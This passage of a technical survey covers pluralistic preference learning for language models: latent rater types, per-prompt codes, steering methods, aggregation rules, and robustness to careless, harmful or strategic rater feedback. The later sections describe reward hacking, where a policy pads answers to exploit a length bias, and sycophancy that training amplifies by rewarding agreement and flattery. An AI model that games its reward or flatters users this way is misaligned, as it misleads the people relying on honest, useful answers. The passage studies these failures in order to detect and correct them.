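A developer can assume that raters belong to a few types instead of placing them on continuous dimensions. If the types were known, the developer could train a separate policy for each. The types are usually unknown, so Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting unlabelled groups. EM-DPO starts with one policy for each type and repeats two steps.

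In the first step, it calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, using the same application of Bayes' theorem that gave Ana a 94% chance of liking detail. For type k, the probability is proportional to

share of type k × product over the rater's comparisons of P(the rater's choice, given type k)

In the second step, it sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities and retrains each policy with DPO. A comparison from a rater who is 92% likely to be type 1 gets a weight of 0.92 in training that type's policy and 0.08 in training the other's. The assignment is called soft because no rater has to belong entirely to one type.

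Suppose Ana chose the detailed answer in eight of ten comparisons and Ben chose it in two of ten. Under the starting policies, type 1 chooses it 60% of the time and type 2 chooses it 40% of the time. Ana is then about 92% likely to be type 1, and Ben is equally likely to be type 2. Refitting raises type 1's rate to 75%, then to 80% after another round. If Ana had chosen the detailed answer in three of four comparisons and Ben in one of four, the two rates would drift slowly back towards 50%, because chance alone could easily produce that difference.

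The starting policies have to differ, because if they were identical, every rater would be equally likely to belong to each type and retraining would produce identical policies again. EM can also converge to a poor solution, so developers normally run it from several starting points. Shirali and colleagues object that EM-DPO is not guaranteed to find the right policies and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

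In an early test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 200 raters of three types, with ten comparisons each. Each type strongly preferred a different one of three responses. EM-DPO recovered the proportions of the types exactly, at 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, whereas ordinary DPO served only the largest group. This was an easy case, with three possible responses and no language model. EM-DPO did much less well in the test on short phrases described earlier. (The next section covers how to choose one policy that is fair to several types.)

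### Inferring what matters for each prompt

*Latent Preference Coding* (LPC; Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) also uses discrete groups, but to capture differences between prompts rather than raters, and it needs no rater IDs. For example, asking how to kill a Python process calls for less attention to safety than asking how to kill a person. LPC is designed to learn such differences from ordinary comparisons, without separate scores for safety or helpfulness.

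LPC learns a set of vectors, called codes, that are meant to represent the reasons behind people's choices. One small network uses the prompt to assign a weight to each code. During training, a second network calculates its own weights from the prompt, the two responses, and which response was preferred. The loss is the DPO loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, so the first network learns to predict the second's weights from the prompt alone. The policy adds the weighted mix of codes to its internal state before generating each token.

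The objective resembles VPL's, but LPC can't personalise. If Ana and Ben type the same prompt, they get the same weights. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave differences between people to future work.

They tested LPC on UltraFeedback with three language models and three training methods, including DPO. It improved agreement with held-out preferences by 0.5 to 2.6 points in seven of the nine combinations, and reduced it by 0.2 and 0.9 points in the other two. The test set had only 1,000 pairs, so any single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Discrete codes beat a continuous version in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

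Gong and colleagues also report that LPC is robust to noisy labels. To test this, they reversed a proportion of the training labels and added a marker to every prompt whose label they reversed. They then compared LPC with ordinary DPO on the original test data. LPC did better at every level of noise, and its lead was larger with half of the labels reversed than with none. Without the marker, reversing half the labels at random would have left nothing to learn. Real labelling errors have no such marker, so the test shows only that LPC can keep two opposite sets of preferences apart when the prompt indicates which applies.

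Another of their tests was closer to ordinary hidden context. For each pair, they chose at random whether helpfulness or truthfulness would decide the winner, and nothing in the prompt showed which they had used. They did the same with helpfulness and honesty. LPC changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.6 points. Small gains are to be expected, since LPC infers its codes from the prompt, which didn't reveal the rule.

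When the researchers plotted the mixes of codes for prompts from UltraFeedback's different sources, prompts from the same source tended to cluster. They take this as evidence that the codes capture different preferences. However, the sources also differ in topic and wording, which would produce clusters even if people judged all responses the same way.

### Choosing a structure and its size

Codes for prompts suit data that has no rater IDs and in which the prompt largely determines what people want. If people want different things for the same prompt, the developer needs rater IDs and has to choose between shared dimensions and rater types.

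Dimensions describe raters more compactly than types do when tastes combine freely. If raters can like or dislike each of ten qualities independently, there are 1,024 possible types, but ten dimensions with positive and negative weights can represent them all. K types never need more than K basis functions, because each type's reward can be one of the functions. Types suit populations with a few clearly separate groups, such as raters who followed different instructions. They are also easier to examine. If every rater belongs to exactly one type and has made enough choices, rotation ambiguity largely disappears, and only the order of the types is arbitrary.

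Fitting types doesn't prove that they exist. EM will divide a smooth range of tastes into as many groups as the developer specifies, and with many comparisons per rater it will assign most raters to a group with high confidence. One warning sign is that the number of types the data supports keeps rising as more data is added, because each new type covers a narrower slice of the range. Small types also have little data. In a panel of 200 raters, a type with a 5% share has data from only about ten people.

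Researchers usually choose the number of dimensions, types or codes by trying several values and comparing predictions on held-out data. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 basis functions for LoRe. Gong and colleagues tried between 8 and 256 codes, and accuracy peaked at 32 to 64. In the Community Alignment test, RBD did about equally well with 1 to 20 basis functions, which makes sense if all its accuracy came from the shared reward. The comparison should therefore include a model with no personal terms.

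Average log-probability may be a better measure than accuracy of how well a model predicts a rater's choices. If Ana picks the detailed answer 90% of the time, a model that gives that answer a 60% probability is as accurate as one that gives it 90%, because both predict the same choice. Their average log-probabilities differ, at −0.55 for the first model and −0.33 for the second. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the train-test split also matters, since a model could otherwise memorise which response usually wins.

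Small differences between settings can easily arise by chance during training. In Eldagla and colleagues' runs, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, while the settings they wanted to compare differed by about 0.1. They therefore gave every run the same starting values. Averaging over several starts would also show whether the chosen number depends on one lucky run.

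## Steering a model with the recovered preferences

A reward function fitted to Ana's choices can only rank responses; the policy writes them. To change what she reads, a developer still has to make the policy follow her preferences, and this can fail even if the reward function predicts her choices well.

A change in the policy's output isn't proof of success either. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend comparing the output before and after steering with independent evidence of what people want:

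improvement = (distance from default output to people's preferences) − (distance from steered output to people's preferences)

Suppose a group of users wants paragraphs for 60% of requests and bulleted lists for the rest. The default model writes paragraphs 20% of the time, and the steered model writes them 100% of the time. Steering has changed the output a lot, but both models are 40 percentage points from what the group wants, so the improvement is zero.

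### Giving the policy the rater's vector

The most direct way to steer a model is to give the policy the same vector z that the reward model uses. Poddar and colleagues train such a policy by drawing random values of z from the prior and rewarding the policy according to each one, so it can learn to act differently for different people. When a new user answers some comparisons, VPL's encoder estimates their z and the policy adapts without further training.

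One training run therefore covers all users, but the policy has to learn good behaviour for every z that the prior can produce. Any fault in the encoder also affects the policy. If the encoder has the posterior collapse that Kim and Kim found, the policy will treat everyone the same.

Poddar and colleagues tested policies only in simulated control tasks. In one, a robot arm had to put a box in whichever of two places the user preferred. VPL's policy did so, while policies trained on ordinary or distributional rewards ignored the user's preference. In another, users wanted kitchen objects sorted by different attributes, such as function or material. VPL followed the preferred attribute, though its accuracy depended on how many comparisons the user had answered. The household tasks needed only a single decision, so the policy could pick the option with the highest predicted reward. Writing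 a long response is much harder, and the language experiments measured only how well the reward model predicted choices.

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. Training separate matrices for each user would take a lot of data, so the method infers a vector from a few of the user's interactions and generates the matrices from that vector. All users share the network that does this.

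A preference vector works only with the model that trained with it. A developer who replaces the policy usually has to retrain or realign the new one, as *POPI* (2025) points out. *POPI* instead uses a written summary of the user's preferences, which any language model can read. GPT-4o, for example, was able to use the PLUS summaries.

### Combining rewards while the model writes

A developer can also apply the user's weights at generation time, without changing the policy. The simplest version generates, say, 16 responses, scores each with the user's weighted sum of rewards and returns the one with the highest score. The weights can change from one request to the next without retraining. However, this takes 16 times as much generation, and a user who wants a short response can't get one if none of the 16 is short. Choosing from more candidates also makes it more likely that the top response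 scored well because of a flaw in the reward functions.

Another version combines several policies, each trained on one reward with the same reference model and KL weight. If the user's weights add up to one, the ideal policy for the weighted reward can be found by raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a policy trained for detail gives the long answer about Paris 90% of the time, and one trained for brevity gives it 20%. Their odds of giving the long answer are 9 and 0.25. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, so the combined policy gives the long answer 60% of the time.

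This formula is exact for whole responses, but language models write one token at a time. Combining the probabilities token by token is an approximation, because the best next token depends on how the rest of the response will turn out. Every policy also has to run for every token, so using five rewards takes about five times as much compute as using one. Wu and Bodhwani add that no set of weights can recover a perspective that is missing from all the components.

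### Merging separately trained policies

A developer can merge five models into one to avoid running them all at once. They train a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters in proportion to the weight the user gives each reward. Each additional reward requires another training run, but changing the user's weights only requires averaging the parameters again, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single policy.

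Averaging the parameters of two policies doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies two parameters. If one copy has the values 1 and 3, and the other has 3 and 1, both output 3, but the merged copy has 2 and 2, so it outputs 4. Copies that have stayed close to their shared starting point tend to merge more predictably, but a half-and-half merge of the detail and brevity policies won't necessarily write medium-length answers. The developer has to check the output of the mixes that users will receive.

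If raters fall into a few types, the developer can give each user the policy for their type instead of merging the policies into one, as EM-DPO allows. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. If the system assigns a user to the wrong type, that user gets a policy trained for a different type of person.

### Steering from anonymised feedback

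Kalra and colleagues go further and train a new policy for each user, without needing rater IDs in the original data. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), is for control tasks, and they tested it on simulated driving and robots.

In the anonymised version, a network learns, without using any preference labels, to turn each recording of behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison in the crowd's data, P3L subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may want what another avoids.

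A new user compares some pairs of recordings, and P3L sets

weight of a direction ∝ exp(average of ln σ(direction · difference))

where the average is over the user's answers and each difference is again the preferred recording minus the rejected one. Suppose one direction gives each of the user's choices a probability of 80%, so its opposite gives 20%. Another direction is irrelevant to this user and gives 50% both ways. After rescaling, the four weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. The irrelevant direction and its opposite cancel out, which leaves a weight of 0.3 on the direction the user cares about. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the resulting reward.

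This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs that anonymous choices can't reveal how preferences vary, because the information about what a person wants comes from that person's own answers. Reversing every label in the crowd's data would leave the PCA directions unchanged, so these directions mainly describe how the recorded behaviours differ, much like WIMHF's measurable preferences.

The hardest test took place in a simulated kitchen, where each user wanted the robot to do one task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The researchers also tried a version of P3L that used rater IDs to learn its representation of the recordings.

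| Possible tasks | Choices predicted, no IDs | Tasks completed, no IDs | Choices predicted, with IDs | Tasks completed, with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% | 33.4% | 100% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 24.3% | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 72.2% | 4.6% | 78.4% | 66.1% |

With three tasks, the two versions predicted choices almost equally well, but the policies trained with IDs succeeded more than three times as often. With four tasks, VPL predicted only 51.7% of choices correctly, barely better than chance, yet its policies succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for anonymised P3L. Results varied widely between runs, so that last difference may be due to chance. Still, prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how often policies succeeded, probably because accuracy tests use existing recordings, while a policy in training can find new behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

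P3L did better in a simpler task, where a robot arm had to reach one of four goals. The anonymised version earned an average reward of 28.6, compared with 31.7 for the version with IDs, 20.4 for VPL and 16.7 for a single reward model. The researchers also left some kinds of user out of the training data, then adapted the models to them with 30 answers each. Anonymised P3L correctly predicted 94% of these users' choices, compared with 42% for VPL, but their policies' rewards were much closer, at 22.7 and 19.6.

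Fitting P3L took less than 15 seconds in the three tasks that Kalra and colleagues timed, while VPL took between about two minutes and five hours. But a policy must then be trained separately for each new user. That may be practical for a household robot with one owner, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

### Adjusting sparse features inside the model

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to steer a language model without changing its parameters. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) attaches one to a single layer of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and trains a small network, called an adapter, to strengthen, weaken or leave alone each of the autoencoder's features at every token. The autoencoder's decoder turns these adjustments into a vector, which is added to the model's activations.

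They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model or KL penalty. Because the preferences were pooled, the experiment tested feature steering as a way to obtain the policy but did not test personalisation. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Version | Preference loss (lower is better) | Maths problems solved | Win rate on open-ended requests |
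|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Steered | 2.46 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Steered without style features | 2.62 | 18.6% | 5.6% |

The steered model had a lower preference loss than a fully fine-tuned one, which scored 2.74. But the steered model's responses had become largely incoherent, and an AI judge almost never preferred them to the benchmark's reference responses. The fully fine-tuned model still solved 77.8% of the maths problems, so the preference data alone can't explain the steered model's collapse at this size. With the 2-billion-parameter model, however, full fine-tuning also cut maths performance from 53.5% to 4.4%.

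Because the features have descriptions, Ferrao and colleagues could examine what the adapter had learned. They used a language model to identify features related to style, such as punctuation and list formatting, and to concepts such as honesty and safety. In the larger model, switching off the adapter's adjustments to style features raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21. Doing the same for honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.67, although there were more of them. The adapter had therefore lowered the loss mostly by changing presentation.

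Retraining the adapter without access to style features recovered only a small part of the lost quality, as the last row of the table shows. In the smaller model, it cut the maths score from 7.1% to 2.0%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed features to extreme values because it had no KL penalty, and that features for style and reasoning overlap. They present the method as a way to diagnose preference training rather than a replacement for fine-tuning. A slider for Ana's preferred level of detail could have the same problems, so a developer would need to limit its range and check what else it changes.

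### Personalising one feature at a time

Readable features also let a developer personalise some preferences and leave others alone. Movva and colleagues tried this with WIMHF on the Community Alignment data, personalising only the choice between paragraphs and lists. This was the most divisive feature in their mixed-effects model of individual raters (about 18% prefer paragraphs).

They first fitted a shared model to the half of raters with the fewest labels. For each of the other raters, they estimated a personal coefficient for this one feature from between 1 and 16 conversations and kept everything else the same. The crowd's coefficient served as a Bayesian prior, so a few odd choices couldn't move the estimate far. For example, if the prior has the mean of −0.37 and standard deviation of 0.42 that they estimated across raters, and the estimate from Ana's choices alone is 0.5 with a standard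 error of 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.09. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.2 and the combined estimate would rise to 0.34.

With 16 conversations per rater, personalising this feature raised the AUC on held-out choices by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random.

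The gain is small but statistically significant. In the reward-basis study of the same dataset, personal deviations did not improve predictions. The difference may arise because estimating one number per rater leaves less room for noise than estimating a set of weights. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that opaque methods might produce larger gains.

The experiment didn't include training a policy on the personalised scores, so it doesn't show that users would receive better-formatted answers. None of the policy experiments described above ran on a commercial assistant, so they aren't evidence of what developers use in their products.

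### Why format and not politics

Movva and colleagues chose to personalise format partly because it is low-risk. If the system wrongly infers that a user likes lists, she gets a slightly annoying answer, but she can see the problem and ask for paragraphs. She may not notice if the system infers her politics and slants its answers to match. They warn that unrestricted personalisation could lead users into echo chambers.

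Policy training could make a personalised model much more slanted than the user's choices suggest. Suppose Ana picks the response that agrees with her politics 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then adds about 0.85 to a response's reward. At a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing with her by about 4,800. If the reference model agreed with her half the time, the personalised one would agree 99.98% of the time, compared with 70% in her own choices. A pooled reward model wouldn't learn this slant if raters were evenly split on the issue.

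Flattery is a related risk. Raters may reward praise and agreement even when an honest answer would serve them better, and a personalised reward can also capture which opinions a particular user wants confirmed. The risk may grow when training relies on users' own reactions, because a user may respond warmly to a compliment whether or not it was deserved. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, learns directly from conversations, using both a user's long-term history and their feedback on individual turns.

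A critic could reply that the developer is then choosing for the user. Ana may want advice that reflects her religion or her views on the environment, and she could reasonably object to a company deciding that only her tastes, such as a liking for bullet points, count. The shared default isn't neutral either, because it reflects the pooled choices of the raters the developer hired. The boundary between taste and values is also unclear. For example, Community Alignment has features for recommending budget or luxury options and for emphasising sustainability, which could count as either.

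This objection is strong against refusing such requests, but weaker against not guessing users' preferences. If Ana asks for a religious perspective, she knows she is getting one and can ask for another, but she makes no such choice when the system infers her religion from 16 conversations. Developers could therefore infer format preferences automatically, change value-laden features only when the user asks, and show users the current settings. They would still decide which features belong in each group, so they should publish the list.

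### When one policy must serve everyone

Sometimes a developer has to give everyone the same answer, for example when writing a public notice or setting a chatbot's default behaviour. The developer then needs a rule for combining the recovered preferences.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose protecting the worst-off group. They use expectation-maximisation to fit a separate reward model to each hidden group of raters, then train one policy to maximise

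lowest value over groups of (the group's average reward − β × KL distance)

The MaxMin-RLHF paper also proves that ordinary RLHF leaves each sufficiently distinct group worse off than a policy tailored to that group would leave it. The guaranteed minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and shrinks as its share of raters rises. In an experiment on film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. When groups want incompatible things, no single policy can close the gap for all of them, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

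A third rule minimises the largest regret, where a group's regret is its utility under its favourite policy minus its utility under the chosen one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on heart transplantation, discusses this rule as a way to make decisions when someone's values are uncertain. The same calculation works with groups of raters in place of possible values. In this made-up example, each rule picks a different policy:

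| Policy | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average utility | Worst-off group's utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 4 |
| Medium answers | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | **2** |
| Concise answers | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | **4** | 5 |

Maximising average utility means choosing detailed answers, although the minority gets nothing from them. Protecting the worst-off group means choosing concise answers, which give the minority one more unit of utility than medium answers would but make the majority lose half of its possible utility. Minimising the largest regret means choosing medium answers, because neither group loses more than 2 units compared with its favourite.

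Each rule has a weakness. The average depends on group sizes, so it would choose medium answers if the minority made up more than 40% of users. The other two rules ignore group sizes and would make the same choices even if the minority were 1% of users.

The worst-off rule also needs a shared zero point, which comparisons can't provide, as the earlier example with Ana's and Ben's types showed. The regret rule, like the average, doesn't need one, but its choice depends on which options are available. If we add a fourth policy worth 0 to the majority and 12 to the minority, that policy isn't chosen under any of the rules, but the regret rule's choice changes from medium to concise answers.

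When a group is small, the MaxMin-RLHF policy may depend entirely on a reward model fitted to very few comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair in that case and proposes learning a representation that all groups share.

More data would make the numbers in the table more accurate, but it wouldn't show which column to use. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on mathematical grounds, but still call the choice of rule a social and policy question. The result can also depend on how the groups are defined. If the two groups in the table had equal weight, medium answers would have the highest average, 5.5, compared with 5.0 for detailed ones. If the majority were then split into two groups with identical preferences, and all three groups had equal weight, detailed answers would win again, by 6.7 to 6.3.

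## Making training more robust to bad or conflicting feedback

A model that follows its raters' preferences closely will also follow the bad ones. Raters sometimes click without reading. They may prefer an answer that a developer has good reason to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. They may reward a feature like length that tends to accompany what they want, and a few may answer dishonestly to steer the model. Fixing one of these problems can leave another untouched or make it worse. For example, keeping only the ratings that most raters agree on removes careless clicks, but it also keeps any harmful preference that most raters share.

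### Careless labels

Knowing what a rater usually likes makes it easier to tell a mistake from a preference. Suppose 10% of labels are random clicks, and attentive raters as a group choose the detailed answer 90% of the time. If a rater chooses the concise answer, there is about a 36% chance that the click was random. But if that rater's other choices show that they pick concise answers 90% of the time when paying attention, the chance is only about 6%.

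Methods for handling careless labels often judge raters against an answer assumed to be correct. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true label of each comparison together with the reliability of each rater, then uses the reliability scores to control how strongly each comparison changes the model. The paper reports better robustness on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but notes that very few public datasets have several labels per comparison. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with feedback from ordinary, unvetted users. It shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and filters or weights their feedback according to which they prefer. A user who likes brevity could lose influence this way if the weaker model writes shorter answers.

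Another option is to check whether each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM data where a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 29% of ratings for equivalent prompts with different wording differed by more than 15 points. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

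Filtering out inconsistent raters can itself introduce bias. In PluriHarms, more consistent raters judged content more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards lower harm ratings. Part of the correlation may come from the scale, though, because someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent whether or not they read the prompts. The paper leaves open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the reward model.

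### Raters who change during the work

A rater who pays full attention may still choose differently after six hours of reading distressing conversations. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that fatigue, stress and exposure to disturbing material could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They suggest that raters under strain may prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

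Their model is simple. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the pooled chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then gives the comforting answer a lead of about 0.12, and at a KL weight of 0.1 the ideal policy gives it 77% of the time, up from 50%. (These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.)

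Hiring more raters in the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it adds less information than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on held-out choices wouldn't reveal the shift if those choices came from raters in the same state.

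Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot responses work in similar conditions. Their proposed pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model. This could validate the measurements, but it couldn't show that raters' stress caused any differences between the versions. A more direct test would use rater IDs and timestamps to check whether the same person's choices drift over a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for topic. Without such a check, a vector meant to represent a rater's preferences might partly reflect fatigue.

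### Harmful preferences

The strongest preference WIMHF (the sparse-autoencoder method described earlier) found in the LMArena votes was against refusals. Visitors were paying attention and repeatedly chose unsafe answers over proper refusals, so a filter for careless raters would have kept their votes. A readable feature is more useful here because it lets a developer find the affected comparisons without rejecting a rater's other choices.

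Movva and colleagues ranked the LMArena comparisons by how strongly they showed the refusal feature, then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of the top-ranked comparisons so that the refusal won. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the original labels and on the altered ones, and tested each version on RewardBench 2. Reversing the labels raised accuracy on the safety part from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%). Accuracy on the other parts, including maths and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

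The original score was so far below chance that the reward model must have learned to favour unsafe answers, and the reversals removed much of that tendency. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Another problem was that visitors disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this effect remained after the researchers controlled for refusals. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the altered labels would behave.

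Reversing a label has a stronger effect than deleting it. Suppose 90 of 100 similar comparisons favour the unsafe answer and 10 favour the refusal. If a developer deletes 50 of the 90, the unsafe answer still wins 40 to 10. If they reverse those 50 instead, the refusal wins 60 to 40. Reversal can change which answer the reward model scores higher while leaving most of the data alone, but the reversed labels record choices that nobody made.

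The developer also decided which preference was wrong. Most people would agree with reversing votes against a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime. Reversals are harder to justify when the chatbot won't discuss abortion or treats an ordinary medical question as dangerous, and a feature described as "refuses the user's request" could cover those cases too. Reversing labels further down the ranked list would probably affect more of them. Before reversing any labels, a developer should read examples from the whole range they plan to change, and afterwards test the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

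The same votes also affect how people judge models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with reversed labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Features that predict choices but aren't wanted

A reward model can learn a feature that predicts people's choices without causing them. If good answers in the data tend to be long, length will predict which answer wins even when raters care only about the content. The policy can then learn to raise its score by adding words instead of improving the answer. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the difference between what the reward measures and what people want.

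Even a weak association between length and preference can produce a large error in the reward model. Suppose that, between otherwise similar answers, raters choose the one that is 100 words longer 57% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.28 points. If the reward model applies the same bonus to every further 100 words, an answer with 1,000 extra words gains 2.8 points, the same advantage as an answer that raters prefer 94% of the time. Raters may never have seen an answer that long, in which case nothing in the data corrects the error.

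More training against such a reward can therefore make the output worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the score from the trained reward model kept rising after the score from a larger reference model had begun to fall. They also describe a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how training amplifies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In that analysis, sycophancy grows if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief tend to earn higher rewards than its other answers.

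Developers can use readable features to spot problems in feedback data before training. In HH-RLHF, WIMHF found that raters disliked expressions of uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on that dataset made models more overconfident. Developers can also check whether raters agree about a feature. For example, some people like long answers because they want detail, so removing length from everyone's reward could make the policy worse for them.

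One possible repair is to split the reward in two while fitting it:

score = score for content + γ × length

The developer then trains the policy on the content score alone. WIMHF includes a similar length term, but only to measure the effects of other features. In a reward model, the split may fail because the network that scores content also receives the whole text, so it can learn to base its score on length. If useful detail usually takes more words, the model can also assign some of the credit for that detail to the length term.

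Reward models with readable features, such as SARM, let developers control an unwanted feature more directly by reducing its weight. However, this also affects anything else that activates the feature. Removing features is risky too. In the *Anatomy of Alignment* experiments, retraining without style features made the smaller model even worse at maths.

Better comparisons can fix the problem in the preference data itself. Movva and colleagues suggest sampling responses to protect against the unwanted association. For length, the two answers in a pair could have the same number of words, or the shorter one could contain more information. This takes more work than editing a weight, but it gives the reward model evidence about what raters value when length and information don't increase together.

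### Raters who answer strategically

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have a reason to lie because ordinary reward models follow the Borda count. Suppose a prompt has a detailed answer, a concise one and an off-topic one. Fifty-five percent of raters like the detailed answer best, the other 45% like the concise one best, and everyone ranks the off-topic answer last. The table shows each answer's average win rate if the raters are honest, and if those who favour the concise answer pretend that the detailed one is the worst.

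| Answer | Everyone is honest | Supporters of the concise answer lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | **77.5%** | 55% |
| Concise | 72.5% | **72.5%** |
| Off-topic | 0% | 22.5% |

The minority gets its favourite answer to the top by choosing an answer it dislikes over the favourite's main rival. Not everyone in the minority needs to do this, since the result changes once slightly more than 10% of all raters lie. If the majority lies in the same way, the detailed answer wins again, but the off-topic answer that nobody wants comes second.

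*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, including rules that choose the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if one exists. Such a rule would still pick the detailed answer here, because 55% of reported choices favour it over each alternative. The paper also suggests modelling differences between raters, so that an attacker can't exploit the average.

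*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can still gain by lying when the system models each of them separately. Suppose Ana cares only about detail and another rater only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If each rater honestly reports a weight of 1 on the quality they care about, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system chooses A. If Ana also pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, the two raters' weights on warmth cancel out. The totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and she gets B. In the paper's worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce the policy's average utility to almost nothing by exaggerating a preference about something that no rater really cares about. The paper also proves that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF,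 which protects the worst-off group.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof builds on a classic result in voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and may therefore ignore what nearly everyone wants.

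The proposed compromise estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the first rater reports −10, the average falls from 0.58 to −1.42, but the median stays at 0.6. To allow for estimation error, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

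This guarantee assumes that the policy can change each feature independently, for example by making an answer warmer without making it less detailed. The utility guarantee also depends on the median being close to the mean, which fails when a minority has a strong preference. If 20% of raters put a weight of 10 on mentioning the Pell Grant and 80% put −1, the mean is 1.2 and the median is −1. Using the median protects against one person's exaggeration, but here it also removes the influence of the students who need the grant. The paper supports the method with proofs but doesn't test it on a language model.

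Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a different strategyproof rule. For each request, it picks a rater at random and gives the answer that person would choose. Raters can't gain by lying, because their reports matter only when they are picked. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would mention the grant 20% of the time, for an average utility of 0.24 out of a possible 1.2. In other invented populations, the loss can be arbitrarily close to total. But the rule lost only a limited share of the best average utility on four real datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

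They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions. This is consistent with the Borda example because the two results assume different policies. In their model, the policy chooses between two answers at a time, roughly in proportion to raters' choices, so choosing an off-topic answer only makes off-topic answers more common. The proof also requires that raters always choose the answer they prefer and that the mix of comparisons is the same in training and in use. In the Borda example, the policy gives only the top-scoring answer. The incentive to lie therefore depends partly on how the policy is trained, and a low KL weight brings the policy closer to the Borda case.

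None of these papers measures how often raters lie. A contractor who will never use the model has little to gain by lying, while a company whose chatbot competes on a public voting site may have a lot to gain.

### A minority can look like noise

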